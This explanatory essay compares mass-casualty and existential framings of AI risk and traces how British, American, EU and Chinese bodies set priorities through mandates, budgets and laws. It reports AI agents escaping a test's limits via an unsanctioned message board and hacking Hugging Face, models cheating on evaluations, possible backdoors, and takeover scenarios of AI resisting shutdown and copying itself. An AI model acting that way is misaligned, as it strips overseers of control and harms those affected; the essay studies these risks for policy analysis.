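# Mass-casualty and existential framings of AI risk: how each shapes government priorities

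## Two kinds of AI catastrophe and who in government deals with them

Governments describe the most severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. One is an event that kills many people but that humanity survives, such as a biological attack. The other is an event from which humanity never recovers. Such a description becomes a *framing* when officials derive their priorities from it. The difference between the two framings matters for policy only if it leads a government to adopt substantially different tests, rules and budgets.

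Two scenarios illustrate the difference. In one, a small group uses an AI system to help make and spread a pathogen. The epidemic kills a million people, hospitals in several countries collapse, and governments close their borders, but ordinary life resumes some years later. In the other, nobody sets out to do harm. Companies and ministries hand more and more of their work to AI systems whose goals turn out to differ from what their makers intended. The systems acquire money, computers and influence and resist being switched off, and people permanently lose the power to decide their own future. In some versions of this scenario, everyone also dies.

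### How bad the outcome is

The epidemic is a *mass-casualty scenario*, an event that kills or injures many people but leaves humanity able to recover. Such events vary enormously in size. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, put the deaths from COVID-19 at 7 million, with upper estimates of 20 million. Their highest figure for the 1918 influenza is 100 million, or 5.4 per cent of the people then alive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put the Black Death's toll at 200 million, which they scale up to four billion in today's population. Humanity recovered from the Black Death too, so the number of deaths alone is not enough to distinguish a mass-casualty scenario from something worse.

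The two kinds of catastrophe are usually distinguished by whether humanity could recover. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Extinction is the plainest case, but Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia. A world in which people depended on AI systems and could never change that would qualify too. Sundaram and Mani caution that the field has no settled definitions. For their own purposes, they group the irreversible collapse of society worldwide with extinction and reserve "global catastrophic risk" for lesser events from which recovery is possible. Their marker for such events is the loss of a tenth of the world's population, a figure they admit is arbitrary. An epidemic that killed a million people would fall far below it.

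Recovery is hard for officials to use as a test because nobody can observe it until long afterwards. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a more practical scale based on whether states can cope. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and at first exceeds it, while an existential event overwhelms all states and ends in irreversible collapse or extinction. The scale suits civil servants, who already organise their work by who has to respond. But its top level combines the failure of all states with irreversible collapse, and the first can happen without the second. A plague could overwhelm every government on Earth and still leave survivors who rebuild over a few centuries.

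Drexel and Withers also complain that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and they want the two terms kept apart. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, instead defines existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, so "catastrophic" can cover a takeover as well as an epidemic. When 28 countries affirmed in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 that AI could produce "catastrophic" harm, a signatory could have had either scenario in mind.

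### What causes it

The two scenarios also differ in who does the harm. *Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot easily stop or reverse. *Takeover* is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work around or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate so many decisions that oversight becomes impractical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds another route, in which AI systems gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence.

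The usual contrast between bioterrorism and AI takeover therefore changes both the severity of the outcome and its cause. Considering severity and cause separately gives four combinations.

| | Humanity can recover | Humanity cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A group uses AI to help make a pathogen, and a million people die | A group uses AI to engineer a pandemic that nobody survives |
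| **Loss of control** | A runaway AI agent disables a country's hospital computers until engineers contain it | AI systems gain lasting power over humanity |

The usual contrast covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. People arguing about priorities often go wrong because they forget the other two.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that an engineered pandemic could threaten humanity's existence, partly because a pathogen can circle the world before anyone mounts a defence, which gives an attacker the advantage. At least one group has had the motive. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people by releasing a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to bring about the end of the world. The argument is weakest on how a pandemic would wipe out humanity. Sundaram and Mani observe that a well-known set of estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord doesn't explain this, whether through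 particular features of the pathogen or through failures along the way. Misuse of AI could also do permanent damage without a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that rulers could make their power irreversible by using AI for censorship and mass surveillance.

AI agents have already escaped human control on a small scale. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee to the UK's minister for AI, describes the incident. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that another AI tool contained the agents where humans could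 not. The break-in was nowhere near a mass-casualty event, but it shows AI systems escaping human direction and people then regaining control.

Researchers' own scenarios show the same pattern. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate their economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others ended in failures of critical infrastructure (two), engineered pandemics (two), a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The sample is tiny, and the team concedes that it may over-represent extinction, which is unusually easy to price.

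Stix and colleagues derive three degrees of loss of control from these cases. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. They separate severity from persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This distinction is useful for questions about recovery, but their graph cannot test it because they used the same cost estimate for both axes. As a result, the graph cannot show a scenario that is severe but brief.

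People conflate severity and cause for a reason. As Uuk and colleagues point out, a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. Unlike a virus facing a vaccine campaign, a capable AI system might plan around the response. Loss of control may well be more likely than misuse to cause permanent harm, but that is a claim about how likely each cause is to lead to each level of severity, and it needs its own evidence.

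Keeping cause and severity apart also makes arguments easier to check. The case for testing whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them rests on cause. It applies to an agent that wrecks a power grid as well as to a takeover, but such tests offer little protection against terrorists whose AI system obeys them. The case for spending far more on prevention because every future generation is at stake rests on severity, and it applies just as strongly to a pandemic that nobody survives. Chin's lists of countermeasures are also organized by cause. Those against intentional harm include checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious users, while those against unintentional harm include analyzing past failures.

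Some measures apply to both rows. If a loss of control can end in an engineered pandemic, as it does in two of the 12 scenarios, then stockpiles and disease surveillance also protect against part of the loss-of-control risk.

Some scenarios don't fit well in either row of the grid. Drexel and Withers give the example of an AI-enabled command system that accidentally sets off an exchange of weapons. Nobody intends the harm, and the AI system may only have malfunctioned, although the likely outcome puts the case with the mass-casualty scenarios. A single event can also belong to both rows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, says that somebody might deliberately set an AI system to escape human control, either out of malice or because they sincerely believe humans should have less control over AI.

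### The bodies that deal with it

A few young government organisations, known as *safety institutes*, do much of the day-to-day work on these risks. They test advanced AI and advise on its dangers. Britain and the United States have both since dropped "safety" from the names of theirs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak announced its creation at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISSI is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing, and "super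 intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. In the European Union, the AI Office oversees general-purpose AI under the AI Act, the bloc's main AI law.

CAISSI has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST still uses that name for work that predates the latest change.

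The work of these bodies regularly involves *evaluations*, which are systematic tests of an AI model or system before or after its release. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can help a novice grow a virus. Others measure *propensity*, which is how likely a model is to act in a certain way when it could, such as concealing its actions from testers.

*Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model*, which a developer can count. Training changes the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, step by step in response to data. The count doesn't directly measure danger, but a regulator can know it before anyone has tested the model, and some rules cover models based on it.

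A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. As the technology improves, a frontier model of 2024 may be ordinary by 2026. Its legal definition varies from law to law.

### What officials call it

Official texts tend to name the cause of a possible AI catastrophe without specifying its severity. Stix and colleagues find references to loss of control in California's Senate Bill 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The word "extinction" appears much less often in official texts.

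On 30 November 2026, for example, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI approaches the ability to build itself. AISI's directors had briefed him on the growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The official account of his remarks, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not mention extinction. It proposes four guardrails for an international agreement. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This guardrail covers both an AI agent loose in a hospital network and an AI takeover, without distinguishing between them.

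"Loss of control" covers a range of outcomes, with extinction at the extreme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and adds that some experts give credence to outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The phrase "extremely costly" means that the range includes cases from which people recover. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not meet that standard, though it would count as loss of control under looser definitions.

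Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that a minister who never says "extinction" isn't thinking about it. The minister may prefer a milder word. Vocabulary alone rarely shows which cell of the grid a government is worried about.

Officials face much the same decisions under either framing. They have to define the harm, preferably in terms a court could apply, and judge how likely it is, using evidence that looks very different for a pathogen than for an AI takeover. They also have to decide how much prevention is worth, what to test AI models for, at what level of computing power or ability rules begin to apply, and how to divide the work among institutions. The two framings may lead to the same choice or different ones on each of these questions. The mandates and money governments give their institutes are better evidence of what they have chosen than their speeches.

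## Reading a government's priorities from its statements, mandates and budgets

Governments show which risks they take seriously through what ministers say, what they write into agencies' mandates, what they fund, and what they require by law. The evidence gets stronger in that order because each step requires a government to give up more. A prime minister can warn about both runaway AI and bank fraud without giving anything up. A mandate limits how an agency's staff spend their time, although a minister can rewrite it quickly. Funding one programme leaves less money for others. A binding duty takes up parliamentary time, annoys the companies that have to comply, and usually outlasts the minister who proposed it.

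Economists call this kind of inference *revealed preference*, which means working out what people want from what they are willing to give up for it. It works less well for governments than for shoppers. A budget reflects what a remedy costs as well as how much officials worry about the problem. Even if ministers feared pathogens and deceptive AI models equally, a high-security laboratory would cost more than a team studying whether models deceive their testers. Laws also lag behind events, and lawmakers find it easier to write duties about familiar harms such as hacking than about an AI takeover, which has never happened.

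Secrecy also makes priorities harder to read from published documents. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says that AISI's work is too sensitive for its full scope to be published. It also leaves out the details of AISI's work on "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that could help either a medical researcher or a weapons maker. Anyone who judged AISI's priorities by counting pages would wrongly conclude that it barely cares about biological weapons.

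Readers can usually learn more about a government's priorities from what a text excludes than from the examples it gives. Officials like lists that begin with "such as", which leave an agency free to work on almost anything, whereas ruling a subject out narrows what it can work on. Comparing each text with the one it replaced also helps.

### What ministers asked Britain's institute to do

British ministers at first gave misuse and loss of control equal prominence. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* lists them as the two areas of focus for the November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park. It is much more concrete about misuse, warning that someone might use AI to help with a biological or cyber attack and that people might die. On loss of control, it refers only to risks from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions.

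*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, also pairs "potential intentional misuse" with "unintended issues of control". The governments at the summit were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they agreed that catastrophic harm could be deliberate or unintentional. They did not mention extinction or ask whether humanity could recover. Since China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the European Union all had to accept the wording, its vagueness is weak evidence of what any one of them believed.

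The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) came closer to describing an existential catastrophe. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper DSIT presented to Parliament, said some experts feared that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". The word "permanent" makes this an existential framing, though the paper attributed the fear to those experts without adopting it. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, conceded that the existence of some of the risks was contentious. She also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's view that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

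The same paper gave the new institute four areas for its early evaluations. The institute would test AI systems for abilities that help attackers, for instance in biology, chemistry or cybercrime, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop those attackers. It would study effects on society, including bias, discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy. It would also check whether systems could do things that could lead to loss of control, such as deceive human operators, copy themselves to other computers or adapt when people try to intervene.

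Fifteen months later, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, by then the secretary of state, announced a change of name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the new name reflected. It also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

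Some journalists saw a retreat. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) called it a significant change in Britain's approach. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both men had an interest in playing down any change, so their assurances don't settle the matter.

A letter Kyle sent ten days later to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, is more useful. Kyle (2025) repeated the list of weapons and crimes and added a point missing from the press release. Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government must not ignore them. He also wrote that his department would continue the work on bias through other programmes, including the Fairness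 Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination.

AISI's later research agenda supports Kyle's account on loss of control. It lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The autonomous systems area covers loss of control. Its team studies whether models can get around the measures meant to control them, and their propensity for severe misbehaviour, including "attempting to permanently circumvent human control". Ministers removed bias and discrimination, but some of the work on society survived, since "human influence" covers manipulation and deception.

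AISI says it chooses areas with the potential for "severe and widespread harm" or threats to national security. It also considers whether the most advanced AI makes a risk worse and whether a government body is best placed to work on the remedy. A mass-casualty scenario can meet all of these criteria. None of them gives extra weight to a harm from which humanity could never recover, so the possible permanence of a loss of control is not why it is on AISI's agenda.

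The agenda also gives a rough idea of where the effort had gone by then. AISI had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and a set of 50 tasks testing whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because one elaborate test can take longer to build than ten simple ones, but they do show that AISI's work on loss of control had gone well beyond mentioning it in a strategy document. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the subject its own chapter and plots models' performance on simplified versions of self-replication and AI research.

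AISI has also changed departments. It started in DSIT, and its website still lists it there. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* records its move to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, which could give its warnings more weight. It also put the institute in the department charged with getting civil servants to adopt AI. Its current mission statement, to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test mitigations, names no specific risk, so it doesn't show which of the two framings takes priority.

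### The directors' letter and the prime minister's warning

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and he had their letter published the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham read the letter's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They thought that AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They added that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

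The directors were warning about a cause of harm. On severity, they referred only to "potentially significant consequences for harm", which could mean anything from a week of hospital closures to the end of human control. They also told the prime minister that they could not rule out a loss of control on the current course, not that they expected one.

Their evidence included cyber tests, in which the length of the tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3.

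An official could use those numbers under either framing, because a model that can carry out a long cyber-attack without help is a better tool for a criminal and would be harder to contain if it acted against its developers' wishes. The numbers show how fast this ability is growing, but they don't show which danger will arrive first.

Burnham also moved between the two dangers, from self-improving AI to a cyber-attack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Investigators were still at work, but he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Britain had also seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to the Straits Times, he also told the committee that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

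Burnham's orders that day were more one-sided than his remarks. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he demanded an urgent investigation of the attack and a review of cyber defences in every department. On human control, he asked companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with evaluations and called for an international agreement. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but its job is to promote AI's opportunities as well as manage its safety.

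This doesn't necessarily mean he cared less about control. A prime minister can order a department to fix its own computers, but most of the laboratories training the most advanced models are in another country. A strong speech about AI takeover may therefore lead to few immediate instructions.

### Washington's "demonstrable risks"

Under its mandate, CAISSI, America's AI testing centre, is to focus its national security evaluations of AI on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST. The Commerce Department wrote that wording in June 2025, when the centre was called CAISI, and kept it when the centre became CAISSI.

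The mandate's three examples all fit the mass-casualty framing, or at least concern misuse. They follow "such as", so CAISSI's staff may also look at other risks. The word "demonstrable" is more restrictive, because nobody can demonstrate an AI takeover before it happens. Read strictly, the mandate therefore favours harms that have precedents or that testers can reproduce in a laboratory.

Which risks count as demonstrable changes with the evidence. In June 2025 an official could reasonably have called an AI agent's escape from its developer's control hypothetical, but not after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Under its existing mandate, CAISI could now test for the abilities and tendencies that made the break-in possible, without taking a view on extinction.

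Some of CAISI's work already deals with misbehaviour by AI models. NIST lists a post by the centre's researchers about models cheating on evaluations of agents. It also asks CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries, out of concern that a rival government may have hidden something in them. A test that can find behaviour a Chinese developer planted might also find behaviour that nobody planted. The mandate's section on American developers instead covers capabilities that may threaten national security.

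Much of the remaining mandate concerns competition. CAISI is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, help industry develop voluntary standards, and ensure American dominance of international standards. It is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. After the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the centre published an assessment of the model. With these tasks, the centre has to divide its attention among more subjects than mass-casualty and existential risks.

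In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House similarly named cyberattacks and weapons, including biological ones, as national security risks that officials should evaluate in frontier models. It also called for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems they can't predict. That gives the government a reason to fund some of the research that people worried about AI takeover want, even if it doesn't accept their reasons for it.

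Newcomers could misread CAISSI's latest name. In most writing about AI risk, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human ability, the kind people usually have in mind when they discuss takeover. The administration applies the term to all AI, so the new name is not a sign that American officials have become more worried about losing control. Similarly, Britain's switch from "safety" to "security" did not prove that its officials had stopped worrying.

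### What the money pays for

Britain's October 2026 Budget is the best available evidence of how a government divides its money among these risks. The Treasury announced the AI package on 24 October, four days before the Budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury gave the package three aims: to spread AI's opportunities around the country, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats.

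Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports £120 million for AISI and £165 million for biosecurity. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reports £130 million for cyber defence, which EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) divides between two programmes. The amounts for AISI, biosecurity and cyber defence add up to the £415 million in the EconoTimes headline.

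American figures are much harder to compare with these. In its spending law for 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. That is less than a tenth of what AISI received in the 2026 package, but the figure is two years older and dates from before both institutes were renamed. American money for cyber defence and biosecurity goes through several departments that CAISI coordinates with, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Those departments defend against all kinds of hackers and pathogens, so their totals would greatly overstate what the United States spends because of AI.

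| Programme | Public money | Which risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **UK:** AISI | £120 million | Misuse and loss of control |
| **UK:** biosecurity, including a new laboratory | £165 million | Mainly misuse; also helps against other outbreaks |
| **UK:** National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Cyber-attacks, whether by people or AI agents |
| **UK:** National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber-attacks, whether by people or AI agents |
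| **UK:** the four programmes together | £415 million | |
| **US:** AI Safety Institute (now CAISSI), 2024 | Up to $10 million | Misuse and loss of control |
| **US:** cyber defence and biosecurity | Spread over several departments | Mostly threats that exist without AI |

Biosecurity and cyber defence together receive £295 million, or 71 per cent of the British security money, and AISI receives the other 29 per cent. Since AISI also works on cyber-attacks, weapons and crime, the share meant specifically for loss of control is at most 29 per cent. If, for illustration, AISI divided its money equally among its six areas of risk, autonomous systems would get £20 million, or about 5 per cent of the total. The true share could be much higher, because AISI also pays for research on testing methods and mitigations that apply to several areas at once.

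The headline figures can't simply be added together because they describe overlapping packages. EconoTimes counts £621 million in itemised allocations, including the £415 million for security. Another £60 million goes to the Sovereign AI Fund. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms combined. The Prime Minister's Office refers to £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It doesn't mention biosecurity, so its total evidently follows a different grouping. Adding the £500 million to the £415 million would probably count AISI and much of the cyber money twice.

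OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for the biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes. Because these resources come from companies and need not be cash, they are better evidence of what the companies were willing to support than of what the Treasury gave up. They therefore give little reason to think that Britain values biosecurity more highly than the table implies.

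Even with these corrections, the 71 per cent doesn't prove that ministers think misuse is more dangerous than loss of control, because laboratories and national defence systems are expensive. Much of the money would also help if an AI system acted on its own, since a better-protected hospital network is harder for both people and AI systems to break into. And the Treasury settled the Budget a month before AISI's directors sent their letter. If the prime minister's warning changed his government's priorities, the change will first appear in the next budget.

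The Treasury announced the biosecurity money 11 days after a public warning. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said on 13 October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Officials can hardly have planned a £100 million laboratory in 11 days, so McCallum was more likely speaking about a priority the government already had. By contrast, Burnham warned about control before there was any new money for it.

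### Duties that companies must obey

The British government's most definite plans for new legal duties concern cyber-attacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose tougher rules on essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The Prime Minister's Office says that organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and face larger fines for breaking the rules. These duties fall mainly on the potential victims. They would apply equally whether the attacker was a criminal gang or an AI agent that nobody had instructed to attack, but they wouldn't require an AI developer to prove that it can control its models.

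In September, Onwurah, the House of Commons committee chair, had written to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient and whether the government was considering statutory requirements. When Burnham spoke on 30 November, he was still asking the companies to cooperate. His speech expressed strong concern about loss of control, and AISI's research agenda clearly reflected that concern, but Britain had not yet imposed a comparable duty on developers.

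CAISI has no such powers either. At NIST's direction, it works with developers through voluntary agreements. Some American states, including California, have gone further, so a federal mandate doesn't show everything American law requires.

The European Union differs on this measure because its institutions have given loss of control a place in a legal regime without relying on leaders' statements about it. The AI Act places binding duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice that helps them comply covers loss of control as well as misuse. If the AI Office seldom enforced these rules, they would be weaker evidence of the EU's priorities than their wording suggests.

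China's official texts also include both causes. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee first published in September 2024, covers the misuse of AI in cyber-attacks and weapons. It also warns that future AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. That is more explicit about takeover than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, which China had joined the year before. But the framework is guidance, not law, so as evidence of priorities it ranks no higher than the mandates. It shows that Chinese officials are willing to name takeover as a risk, but not how much they would spend to prevent it.

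### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of the existential framing say it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and lost jobs. If they are right, a minister who talks about extinction does damage even if no policy follows, because public and press attention is limited.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout.

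The survey result is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that every worry about extinction replaces a worry about something else. It is weaker evidence about the slow effects of years of news coverage, because survey participants see each headline for only a few seconds and don't have to choose which of two stories to read.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people to see which themes had the most potential to mobilise them. Risks to jobs and to children did best, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The team's members work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, and they want governments to reduce the risk of extinction. They therefore had no obvious motive to find that their own side's most dramatic message performs worst, although the result does suit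 their proposed strategy of talking about everyday harms.

The two results are compatible because Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues were interested in what might move people to act. Someone can become more worried about extinction after reading a headline and still do nothing. The campaigners suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

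The same researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In other polls, around 60 per cent said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Concern is evidently common, but few people consider it a top priority. If the public rarely thinks about extinction, it can't be drawing much public attention away from other problems.

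Both studies, however, surveyed members of the public, who can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time. A government institute with a fixed number of researchers has to take someone off one subject to put them on another. Crowding out is therefore more plausible inside a government than among survey respondents, and neither study could have detected it there.

Public opinion may not be the main way the existential framing reaches officials. Drawing on earlier political science research, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions largely determine policy on subjects the public pays little attention to. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the Bletchley summit and a well-publicised statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Britain founded its institute and DSIT wrote about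 permanent loss of control during that period, so ministers were not responding to widespread public alarm.

In at least one case, officials did drop a present-day harm. AISI's founding paper included bias and discrimination, but officials removed them in the February 2025 announcement. In the same announcement, ministers promoted work on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, several of which hurt people now, and didn't mention extinction. National security and crime therefore appear to have replaced bias as priorities.

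A critic could answer that the existential framing had made it easier for AISI to drop discrimination. AISI exists because governments became worried about extreme risks, and an institute told to study "the most serious risks" will always find it easy to leave discrimination to somebody else. This argument has some merit, although the founding paper shows that one institute could cover both subjects for over a year. Kyle said other programmes in his department would continue the work on bias. The critic's case would be much stronger if those programmes had lost money and staff as AISI grew.

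## Defining the harm in law

AISI can study "the most serious risks" for years without deciding how serious a risk must be to count, but legislators have to define catastrophe in terms that a lawyer can apply to facts. Companies need to know what they must report, and a court may have to decide whether a company should have reported something it didn't.

A law can define harm by the number of casualties, the financial loss, the cause, or a combination of these. Hospitals and coroners already record casualties, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a count misses harm that doesn't injure or kill anyone. A financial threshold covers an attack that wipes out a payment system without hurting anyone, but the law then has to define what counts as a loss. California and New York both exclude lost share value, because a company's shares can fall by billions while everything it owns still works.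 Listing causes shows developers what to look for and excludes ordinary accidents, but it misses any route to disaster that nobody thought to list.

The drafter can also define what it means to lose control of an AI system. Such a rule can apply before anyone is harmed, which is valuable if the harm would be permanent. But it is hard to word, because the definition could also cover trivial cases, such as a chatbot that ignores a user's request to be brief.

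### The definitions side by side

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses all four methods. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a certain scale. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

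- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Nearly every duty in the law depends on this definition. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

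The wording leaves gaps. The second route covers only unsupervised cyberattacks, so it may not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, even if 60 patients die. Yet the legislature names AI-enabled hacking as a concern in its own findings. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which would probably exclude the military command system that accidentally sets off an exchange of weapons.

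The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed, used the term "critical harm" and set a higher casualty threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, with at least $1 billion in damage as the alternative. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. It had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from unsupervised conduct by a model that would be a serious enough crime if a person committed it. A model evading control did not qualify as a cause, although developers had to describe how they tested for it.

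That version was also stricter about causation. If a person used a model to hurt others, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer must have had a reasonable way to prevent or mitigate it.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the first text. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for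 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

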